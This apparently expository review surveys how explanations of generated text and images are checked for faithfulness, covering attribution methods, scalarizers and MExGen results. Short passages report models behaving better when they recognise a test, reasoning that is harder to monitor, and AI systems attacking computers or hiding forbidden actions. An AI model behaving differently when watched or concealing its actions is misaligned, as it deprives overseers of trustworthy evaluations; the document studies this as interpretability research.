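# Verifying explanations of free-form text and image outputs from generative models

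## What explanations of generated text and images are, and what a check tests

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples to produce new material of the same kind, such as text or images. An explanation of an output is an account of why the model produced it. For example, a tool may highlight the sentences of a source document that shaped a summary, the model may write out its own reasons, or a researcher may trace an image's style to particular paintings in the training data. People use explanations to decide whether to trust an output, to find faults in a model, and to settle who deserves credit or blame. For all of these uses, it matters whether the explanation is true of the model, which nobody can tell just by reading it.

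### How the models produce text and pictures

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Take a context C (say, a news article) and a query Q (say, a request to summarise it). In the notation that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues use in *CONTEXTCITE* (2024), the i-th token of the response comes from

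r_i ~ p( · | C, Q, r_1, …, r_{i−1})

and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So everything the model has already written becomes input for what it writes next. A second run on the same input can also give a different text, unless the person running it fixes the seed, the number that determines the random choices.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network predicts until a picture remains. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes how a text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers that also reflects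 the tokens around it, and how the network receives these lists as it removes the noise. Many systems then strengthen the prompt's influence by predicting the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerating the difference. In these models, the seed determines the starting noise.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a language model writes a short summary of a forty-sentence article about a flood, and the summary begins "Twelve people died when the river burst its banks." Suppose also that a diffusion model generates a picture from the prompt "a fox in the snow, woodblock print".

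**Input attribution** scores each part of the input for its effect on the output. For the summary, each sentence of the article gets a score, and the sentence in which the police give the death toll might score high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored real news summaries this way. For the picture, each word of the prompt gets a score, and a tool may also map the regions that the word affected.

A **self-explanation** is a model's own account, in words, of why it produced an output. For example, a model asked why it opened a news summary as it did might reply that such summaries should put the harm to people first. Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, counts as a self-explanation when people read it as an account of how the model reached that answer. A diffusion model writes no words, but an image service may use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt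 first. That language model can explain why it added a low winter sun to the prompt, but it has no access to how the diffusion model then used that detail.

**Descriptions of internal activations** are based on the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer and position. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. One turns an activation into a paragraph, the other turns the paragraph back into an activation, and training rewards a close match with the original. For the activation just before the word "Twelve", the paragraph might be "news report, casualty figure about to follow". In the image model, a researcher might find a pattern of activations that accompanies snow and label it "snow". These descriptions can get details wrong, such as naming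 a king whom a text about a dynasty never mentions.

**Training-data attribution** names the training examples that most influenced an output. For the summary, these might be old flood reports that open with the same formula, and for the fox, a set of Japanese prints. Attribution can also apply to a whole group of examples. *GUDA* (2026) studies how a model would behave if an entire artistic style had been absent from its training.

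### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Correctness is a property of the output itself. For example, a summary that says twelve people died is correct on that point if twelve people did die.

A model can give a correct answer but a false explanation of how it reached that answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's model Claude correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got there, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers examined the activations and instead found two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and one working out its last digit. They caution that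 their tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes. They may therefore have missed a carrying step, but they report no sign of one.

A false statement can also have a faithful explanation. Suppose the article says that the flood drove 1,200 people from their homes and killed twelve, and the summary reports 1,200 dead. An input attribution that scores the article's sentence highest is faithful, because that sentence led to the false claim. It is also useful, because it shows the reader which sentence the model misread.

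Plausibility is the easiest of these properties to measure and the easiest to mistake for faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that human raters cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also warned against inferring faithfulness from the fact that an explanation helps its users. A tool could, for example, highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights correctly showed what the model relied on. Real methods can show a milder version of this conflict. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Sun found a trade-off,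 for one type of highlight, between a measure of faithfulness and agreement with human annotators.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

Researchers use "attribution" for two different relations between a statement and a source, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) named corroborative and contributive. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to write it. The same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it, but the sources that caused it depend on the model. Worledge and colleagues define contributive attribution by what the model would have written without the source.

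Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Suppose a copy trained without a certain document answers "at least 3,000 kilometres". The document counts as contributive because the new answer no longer implies the old one. If the copy instead answers "3,475,000 metres", the document does not count, because both answers mean the same thing. Worledge and colleagues used the contributive kind only for training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to documents in the prompt, which is the sense that matters for a summary.

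The two are easy to confuse in chatbot citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a document that happened to match, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so reading it can't show which happened. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition is stricter than the one above. The misread flood sentence is a faithful attribution but would not be a faithful citation. Some earlier work on citations uses "faithfulness" for support alone, so readers need to check what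 each paper means by the term.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a few copied words can move a model's citation to an irrelevant document. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the Ledger article was still there. Planted words moved 14.0% and 14.8% of the tested citations on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on another, and 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, with a much larger model and a different scoring rule. These figures don't measure how often citations are unfaithful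 in ordinary use, because a model might cite faithfully when no words have been planted, and a citation that doesn't move might still have been added to an answer that didn't depend on the source.

### Why free-form output is harder than a label

Much of the older work on explanation dealt with classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", so it is obvious what needs explaining. With a summary, a reader could ask why it opens with the deaths, why its tone is flat, or why it leaves out the mayor, and a picture raises even more questions. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, contrasts the single bit of a yes-or-no label with the millions of bits in a generated image. The checker therefore has to choose which property of the output to examine before testing an explanation. An explanation that is faithful for one property may be worthless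 for another. For example, the police sentence explains why the summary says "twelve" but has nothing to do with its flat tone.

Labels are also easy to compare, since a change to the input either flips the label or doesn't. Summaries are harder to compare because a summary can be right in more than one version. For example, "A dozen were killed in the flooding" shares hardly a word with the original opening but keeps most of its meaning. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deals with this partly by having a separate model score whether the new text implies or contradicts the original sentence. Any mistakes in that model's scores then affect the test result.

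Deleting part of the input sometimes barely changes the output, because the model can fill the gap from what it learned in training. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models may still assign a sentiment to a review after every word that expressed one has been deleted. They take this as a reason to distrust tests that delete input, but grant that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that attributed the answer to the deleted words. Both readings can be right. If the article and the model's training were each enough to produce "twelve", deleting the police sentence would not change the output, even though the model may have used that sentence.

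A model's outputs and self-explanations can vary by chance even when the input is identical, and Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma can change an answer. A checker who deletes a sentence from the input and gets a different summary therefore needs to know how much summaries vary when the input is unchanged.

A check must also account for the order in which the output is generated. If a deletion changes the third word of a summary, every later word follows from a different beginning, so comparing the full texts mixes the deletion's direct and indirect effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold the earlier text fixed and measure only how probable the selected statement remains. However, if the summary gives the death toll twice, the model can copy the second mention from the first, and the police sentence may then get a low score for the repetition. Diffusion models have a similar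 problem because each step works on the result of the previous one. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) points out that a training image's relevance may vary between denoising stages.

Many widely used models are also closed, so an outsider can send a prompt and read the reply but cannot inspect the activations, retrain the model or see its training data. With enough runs, an outsider can still test input attributions and self-explanations. To test activation descriptions or training-data attributions, they have to rely on the developer or study an open model instead.

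### The logic the checks share

Checks treat an explanation as a prediction, because there is no record of the output's true cause to compare the explanation with. An explanation implies something about what the model would do if some condition were different, so the checker changes that condition, runs the model and sees whether it behaves as the explanation implies. The changed case is called a counterfactual.

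If the police sentence produced the death toll in the summary, deleting it should make "Twelve people died" much less probable, while deleting a low-scoring sentence about the weather should barely change that probability. If the model opened with the deaths because it puts harm to people first, then its summary of an article about a flood with no deaths and 1,200 evacuees should open with the evacuees. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applied this reasoning on a larger scale by having other models predict a language model's behavior with and without its self-explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they contained information about the model, but most of the wrong predictions remained uncorrected.

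For activations, the change is made inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They rewrote the description so that it referred to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added enough of this difference, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Those endings would be hard to explain if the description had nothing to do with the model's plan. The other attempts might have failed because the description was poor or because the edit was clumsy, and the experiment doesn't show which.

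For an explanation that cites training data, the counterfactual is a model trained without the cited examples. If a set of woodblock prints gave the fox its style, a model retrained without them should produce a different fox from the same prompt and seed. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) uses this test and treats it as the only reliable one, despite the computation that retraining requires. The test works because separately trained diffusion models tend to produce similar pictures from the same seed. If the picture hardly changes, the explanation probably cites the wrong examples.

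The results of all these tests mean little without a comparison. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The citation rate was therefore 100% with nothing planted, and the planted words lowered it to between 79% and 90%. Without the 100% baseline, the planted words would seem to have made citation much more likely.

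A failed prediction counts against an explanation more heavily than a successful one counts for it, because a success covers only the changes that someone tried. Jacovi and Goldberg expected a determined checker to find a counterexample to almost any method, since an explanation simplifies the model and must leave something out. They concluded that asking only whether a method is faithful is unproductive, and proposed asking how faithful it is for a given model, task or range of inputs. They left the choice of measure as an open problem.

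## What the research agendas ask for

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published several agendas for explaining AI systems. Schneider's 2024 survey deals most directly with generated text and images. He lists eight requirements that are new with generative models or matter more because of them.

| Requirement | What Schneider asks for |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | Explanations should help people verify the model's outputs. |
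| Lineage | They should record who supplied the data and the model, and which data led to a decision. |
| Interactivity and personalisation | Users should be able to ask about the parts that matter to them. |
| Dynamic explanations | The method should choose what to explain for each output, according to a stated goal. |
| Cost | Developers should count the expense of explanations and the value that explanations leak to competitors. |
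| Alignment criteria | Explanations should be helpful, honest and harmless. |
| Security | They should not make attacks on the model or its users easier. |
| Uncertainty | They should convey how confident the model is. |

Schneider counts faithfulness and plausibility among the older requirements, which is why faithfulness is not in the table. He adds that explanations of such complex models will have to be more abstract for people to follow them in a reasonable time. An abstract explanation deliberately leaves things out, so a checker has to decide which omissions are acceptable.

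The requirements on cost and security can conflict with the need to check explanations. Schneider points out that the makers of the language model Alpaca trained it on text from an OpenAI model, which spared them the expense of collecting data from people. Reasoning text is especially valuable for this kind of copying. Explanations can also give an opponent an advantage, as they did in a negotiation study where people asked a model for its decision criteria. Developers therefore have reasons to hide the material that an outside checker needs. Schneider takes no position on how open they should be.

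His twelve research directions mostly concern making more and better explanations. He wants researchers to explain whole conversations as well as single replies, to combine text and pictures in one explanation, and to cover video, 3D objects and actions. He also wants explanations to respond to users' questions in real time and suit different users. He calls for new techniques, particularly those that examine a model's inner workings, and for versions of old techniques that need less computation. Other directions concern hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), complex outputs, bias and regulation, and the ethical risks of explanations.

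One research direction concerns the difficulty of what is being explained. Schneider cites a 2022 experiment by Saha and colleagues in which people judged explanations of data labels. Explanations by GPT-3, an early large language model, got worse much faster than human explanations as the examples got harder. The judges rated quality, not faithfulness, but if faithfulness also falls as examples get harder, a test that uses only easy examples will make a method look better than it is.

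None of the twelve directions is about testing whether explanations are faithful. The closest is the last, in which Schneider says explanations used in legal cases need careful assessment against the alignment criteria, including honesty. He says he leaves the evaluation of explanations out of the survey because the literature is so large. He adds that evaluation is hard because many generative tasks have no benchmark like the one for classifiers, where a checker can try to work out the label from the explanation alone and compare it with the model's label.

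### Two meanings of verifiability

Schneider uses "verifiability" in two senses. In his summary of the requirements, it means that an explanation should help people verify the output. In his longer discussion, he also worries about explanations that nobody can verify. A reader who can't verify an explanation may reject a correct output because the explanation is wrong, or may miss an error in the output.

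An explanation can have either property without the other. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was apparently false, but a reader could still follow its schoolbook steps and confirm that the answer was 95. Schneider says that unfaithful reasoning text may still help people verify an output. Conversely, suppose a researcher shows by retraining that a model wrote "twelve" because of old flood reports in its training data. The explanation has passed a strong test, but the reader still doesn't know how many people died in this flood.

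The difference matters most for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. Schneider says that such systems make answers easier to verify because "the source of information for the answer is known". But, as Wallat and colleagues pointed out, the source that supports an answer may not have caused it. In that case, the citation helps readers verify the output but is not reliable evidence about the model.

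Schneider's main practical concern is the effort that verification takes. When verifying outputs, a reader can look up one police sentence in a few seconds, but rereading forty takes much longer. Verifying an explanation requires runs of the model, access to its activations or, for explanations based on training data, a new round of training. Few readers can do this, so most will have to rely on someone else having tested the method.

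### Choosing what to explain

Schneider treats the size of generated outputs as a separate problem. He distinguishes explanations of a single attribute of an output, such as its tone, from explanations of all its attributes. Highlighting the input usually explains one attribute at most, and he found no technique designed to explain an entire interaction. A model's own explanation can cover more, but it is selective. He gives the example of a model explaining that a picture contains a moving red car "to make the image more vivid". This explains one object and one of its effects, but not the road, the light or anything else in the picture.

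His answer is the dynamic explanation, in which the method selects what is worth explaining. The goal might be to cover the most surprising features of the output, to cover those with the greatest effect on its audience, or to satisfy the person who asked (plausibility). The survey does not address a problem with this last goal. Suppose an explanation of the flood summary accurately describes why the summary opens with the deaths, but never mentions why it leaves out the mayor. Each statement in the explanation would pass a test. However, if the method had selected the opening for explanation because readers like that part of the story, the explanation as a whole would still mislead them.

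A checker would have to test the choice of which properties to explain as well as the statements about them, for example by independently picking some properties of the output and asking for explanations of those. Schneider concedes that complete explanations become less feasible as outputs and models grow. He lists complex outputs among his research directions and says that little is known about which features of a text or image an explanation should cover.

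### What the other agendas say about checking

Liao and Vaughan's roadmap, *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), starts with who needs to understand a language model and why. Explanations are one of four approaches it discusses, along with model documentation, published evaluation results and statements of uncertainty. The aim is for each group to reach an appropriate understanding, so user studies are the natural way to check an explanation. But as Jacovi and Goldberg showed, an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. The roadmap sets out open questions for each approach but does not provide a test to distinguish faithful explanations from those that are only helpful.

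*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by Longo, Brcic and colleagues, including Schneider (2024), is broader, with 28 open problems in nine categories. One of its themes is falsifiability. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. Many explanations don't meet this condition because they claim too little. In one of the manifesto's examples, a program classifies a photograph as "young adult", and a map highlights the person's teeth. The map doesn't show whether the program responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile. Covering the teeth would remove both, so the map would pass that test whichever was the cause. To be properly testable, the explanation would have to specify which feature the program used.

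Longo and colleagues also report a counterargument that researchers often put comprehensibility ahead of faithfulness, and that this is acceptable for most automated decisions as long as the explanation is "satisficing", or good enough. The manifesto's examples of highlighting come from classifiers. To apply falsifiability to a summary, a checker would also need to state in advance what change in the text would count as a failure.

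*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to treating the checking of explanations as a research problem in its own right. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The paper divides this work into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. It warns that researchers have often treated descriptions as findings when they were still hypotheses. The agenda is mainly for people who can inspect a model's internals, so it offers little to a reader who has one puzzling summary and can see only the prompt and the reply.

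At the end of that year, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) made a sharper demand in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that several popular explanation methods have a similar fault, since they can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random settings and have learned nothing. They also ask whether the available evidence could ever single out one explanation, because more data of the same kind won't help if two explanations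 fit all the same observations.

### From complete understanding to present use

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track and had "a real chance of success". Two leading teams have since lowered their aims. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In 2026 Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Nanda and Lindsey both co-wrote the earlier *Open Problems* agenda.

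The Google DeepMind team's reasons came partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features, in the hope that people can recognise each one. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how closely the features reproduced the original activations. Nanda and colleagues now say they could not tell what a given amount of error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

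Their example of the new approach is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They could therefore show that the original result was misleading without a full account of the model. But 8% is a reliable estimate of the true rate only if the subtraction removed the model's awareness of being tested and changed little else.

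Lindsey writes that the team at Anthropic now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

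Not everyone has moved in this direction. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda and estimates that it has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering. The work is scattered, and the two categories overlap somewhat, since Sharkey is listed under both.

### Mechanism, or good enough for a stated use

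Part of the disagreement is about whether a full account of mechanism is within reach. Nanda and colleagues think it is still far off, though they do not say others should stop trying. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that it is much closer than most researchers believe. Many had given up on reading individual neurons because some seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in early networks and weak tools. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started estimated the interpretable share at about 1.7% in an older model.

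These figures are encouraging, but finding a unit with a recognisable job does not yet test an explanation. The warning from Méloux and colleagues applies here, since a fair comparison would show how many units in an untrained network also appear to have a recognisable job. A unit's description also depends on the tool used to study it. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and also seemed to have unrelated jobs. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. He presents his case as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about the neurons, someone would still have to show how thousands of them together led a model to open a summary with the deaths.

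The disagreement is also about whether success at a task is good evidence of understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the pragmatic approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a stand-in task, the further it may drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that researchers who pursue both understanding and task scores will end up pursuing the scores. Its example is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for turning activations into text, which can describe thoughts the model never had. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries around their expected uses. Another replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work.

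A checker needs different evidence for each of the two aims. An explanation of mechanism should predict what happens under many changes to the model and its input, including changes that whoever wrote the explanation never considered. An explanation meant for a particular use must outperform simpler methods at that use, on cases where the right answer is known. The second standard is easier to meet and often sufficient. For example, a monitor that reliably catches cheating is useful even if nobody can say exactly what it detects, although it needs retesting whenever the model changes.

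Some practical uses still depend on a true account of causes. Lindsey lists investigating incidents among his team's priorities, including cases in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They can practise on models with known faults, but the incident itself happened only once, and they have no known answer to check their explanation against. If the explanation is wrong, the developer may correct the wrong fault.

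## Choosing which part of a text to explain and how to score it

A checker can test an explanation of the whole flood summary, of one statement in it, such as "Twelve people died", or of a property such as its flat tone. To measure changes in the text, the checker then needs a scalarizer, a function that turns a generated text into one number. Both choices affect the result. The same explanation of the same summary can pass a test under one scalarizer and fail it under another.

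### The whole response or one statement

If the model reveals its probabilities, the checker can keep the original response fixed and ask how probable it remains after a change to the input. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability of the response's tokens. For a response of ℓ tokens and an altered context C′, the score is

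S = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(r_t | C′, Q, r_1, …, r_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, ℓ

For one statement, running from token i to token j, the score that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use is

p(r_i, …, r_j | C′, Q, r_1, …, r_{i−1})

Suppose the summary has 60 tokens and the statement about the deaths takes up six of them. Deleting the police sentence lowers the log-probability of each of those six tokens by 2 and leaves the other 54 unchanged. The total falls by 12, so the average over the whole summary falls by only 0.2, while the average over the statement falls by 2. With natural logarithms, a fall of 2 makes a token about 7.4 times less probable, and a fall of 12 makes the whole statement about 160,000 times less probable. A checker who looked only at the summary's average could easily conclude that the police sentence hardly mattered.

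Adding the log-probabilities instead of averaging them avoids the dilution, since the total falls by 12 either way. But the total also includes changes in the other 54 tokens. If the deletion raised each of their log-probabilities by about 0.22, the gains would cancel the loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose the average so that an output's length would not affect its score.

A weakness of statement-level scoring is that the score depends on where the statement starts. If the checker selects only "people died", "Twelve" counts as text already written, so the score no longer reflects where the number came from.

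Some services report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, which may not be enough. Removing an important sentence from the input can push a token from the original output off that list, so the score is unavailable in the cases where the input mattered most.

### When the model returns only text

Without probabilities, the checker has to have the model write a new summary from the altered article and compare it with the original summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several scalarizers for this comparison. Suppose the new summary matches the original one except that it gives the death toll as 1,200.

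Embedding similarity uses a second model to turn each summary into a vector, then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Both summaries are about a deadly flood, so the score may hardly change. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, but the wrong number is only one poor match among sixty. BARTScore is the average log-probability that a second model assigns to the tokens of the original summary, given the new one. Like any average, it dilutes the effect of a short statement, and it also reflects the second model's tendencies.

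An entailment score, which rates whether one text implies another, is the most likely of the four to detect the changed death toll, but it is not very sensitive to tone or emphasis. If the checker tests only whether the old summary implies the new one, a new summary that omits the deaths will pass. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore combined the scores for both directions of implication.

### MExGen: from sentences to phrases

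These scalarizers are part of MExGen, a method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed for long inputs. It first scores whole sentences, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. The researchers split at most three sentences for summaries and only one for question answering. This limits the number of model runs and gives detail where it is most likely to be useful.

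They tried three ways of computing the scores. Leave-one-out removes each unit by itself. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over cases where some nearby units are also missing. C-LIME removes up to three units at a time in many combinations, using about ten runs per unit, then fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as attribution scores.

The summarisation tests used 100 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. The models were DistilBART (306 million parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), and the researchers could use Flan-UL2 only through a text interface. For question answering, they used Flan-T5-Large on 200 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The comparison method was PartitionSHAP, which forms its own clusters of tokens and is the default for text in the SHAP software library.

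To grade an explanation, they removed the units it ranked highest and plotted how far the score fell as they removed more. The table gives the area under this curve for the first 20% of tokens removed. A larger area means the explanation found parts of the input that affect the output more.

| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
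| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

MExGen's best version scores highest in every row, but the margin is large only with DistilBART. On XSUM with that model, it scores 14.7 and PartitionSHAP scores 10.7. Even leave-one-out scores 14.1, so most of the lead probably comes from dividing the text into sentences and phrases, and little from the more elaborate algorithms. With Flan-UL2, leave-one-out does worse than PartitionSHAP. The comparison has no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 14.7 would result from removing any units of the same size.

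The choice of scalarizer changed the explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings each scalarizer produced, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlation between the BERTScore rankings and those from a close relative of BARTScore was 0.75 for DistilBART on XSUM and 0.83 for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. Rankings based on log-probability clearly differed from the rest, and the BERTScore rankings were closest to them on XSUM.

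Explanations generally scored best when they were graded with the same scalarizer used to produce them, which is a reason to grade with a different one. Log-probability explanations did well under all three scalarizers used for grading, so the researchers recommend log-probability wherever it is available. MExGen explanations built with BERTScore could still beat PartitionSHAP when graded with log-probability.

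### What people thought of the explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then gave 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company explanations of DistilBART's XSUM summaries and asked which explanation better showed how the model had generated the summary. When C-LIME computed the scores, 54.5% chose the BERTScore version, 35.2% chose the log-probability version, and the rest called them identical. With L-SHAP, 60.2% chose the BERTScore version and 34.1% the log-probability version.

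The participants' judgements did not match the automated results. They rated C-LIME as significantly more faithful than L-SHAP, although both had scored 14.7 in the automated test on this model and dataset. Their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although the automated scores were four points apart.

The researchers acknowledge that the study measured perceived fidelity, which is a form of plausibility. They still suggest that having access only to a model's text may sometimes lose nothing, but the study cannot support this because participants could not see what DistilBART had relied on. *CafGa* (Boyle and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that lets users divide the input into segments themselves. In a study reported in the paper, people found the system's explanations more useful than those of MExGen or PartitionSHAP, but usefulness, like plausibility,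 does not establish faithfulness.

### Scoring only the tokens that depend on the input

Many tokens in a response follow from grammar or from the words just before them, so researchers who study models that answer questions about pictures have tried leaving those tokens out of the score. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, but answers Vincent van Gogh when the painting is completely blurred. If the researchers fix the original answer and blur the picture, many of the answer's tokens stay about as probable as before. For example, once the model has written the first piece of "Leonardo", it can predict the rest of the name with or without the picture.

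Xing and colleagues compute each token's log-probability with the real picture and subtract its log-probability with the blurred one. They exclude the answer's first token, keep the other tokens whose difference exceeds a threshold, and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens they keep. Across three datasets and two measures, this did better than scoring the whole sentence in four of six comparisons and slightly worse in the other two. *GLIMPSE* (2025) weights each token by its relevance instead of using a strict cut-off.

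The choice of which tokens to score can greatly change how good a method looks. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested their method, EAGLE, on image captions, scoring either the full sentence or only the sensitive tokens. They counted a token as sensitive if its score changed by more than 0.2 when they masked the whole image. In a test that restores the most important regions first, EAGLE led the best rival by 12.7% on full sentences and by 29.6% on sensitive tokens, with the same model and captions.

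Chen and colleagues also warn that comparing a token's probability with the full image and with no image is an unreliable way to find such tokens. The probability can rise and then fall as parts of the image return, so it may be similar at both endpoints even though the image mattered. They propose tracking the probability at every step, but they used the simple comparison to pick the sensitive tokens for their own evaluation.

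The same method would work for the flood summary, with a blank page in place of the article. It would probably keep "Twelve" and drop "when the". However, it would also drop any statement the model could have produced from its training alone, which is where a reader most needs to know whether the model used the article. Xing and colleagues faced a similar limit with whole answers. They excluded questions that the models could answer largely without the picture, which left 34% to 47% of each dataset.

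### Scoring a property with a classifier

A summary can keep a flat tone even if every word changes, so the tone does not belong to any particular token. To explain properties like this, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, run the prompt several times, score each output with a classifier, and combine the scores. They then look for the smallest set of words or sentences in the prompt that, when masked, moves the combined score across a chosen threshold.

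The researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average sentiment score rose above zero, so the word explains why the stories were negative on average. But many of the new stories were still negative. If the researchers had asked what made very negative stories possible, "horrible" might not have been the answer.

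In a larger test, two small language models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. Goethals and colleagues collected the 20 words most often identified in their explanations as the cause of right-leaning stories, relative to how often the words appeared. Among headlines they had not yet analysed, those richest in these words led to right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Some of that gap could be due to subject matter, since the words included names such as Netanyahu. But when they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the rate fell to 31.4%, so the wording seems to matter as well.

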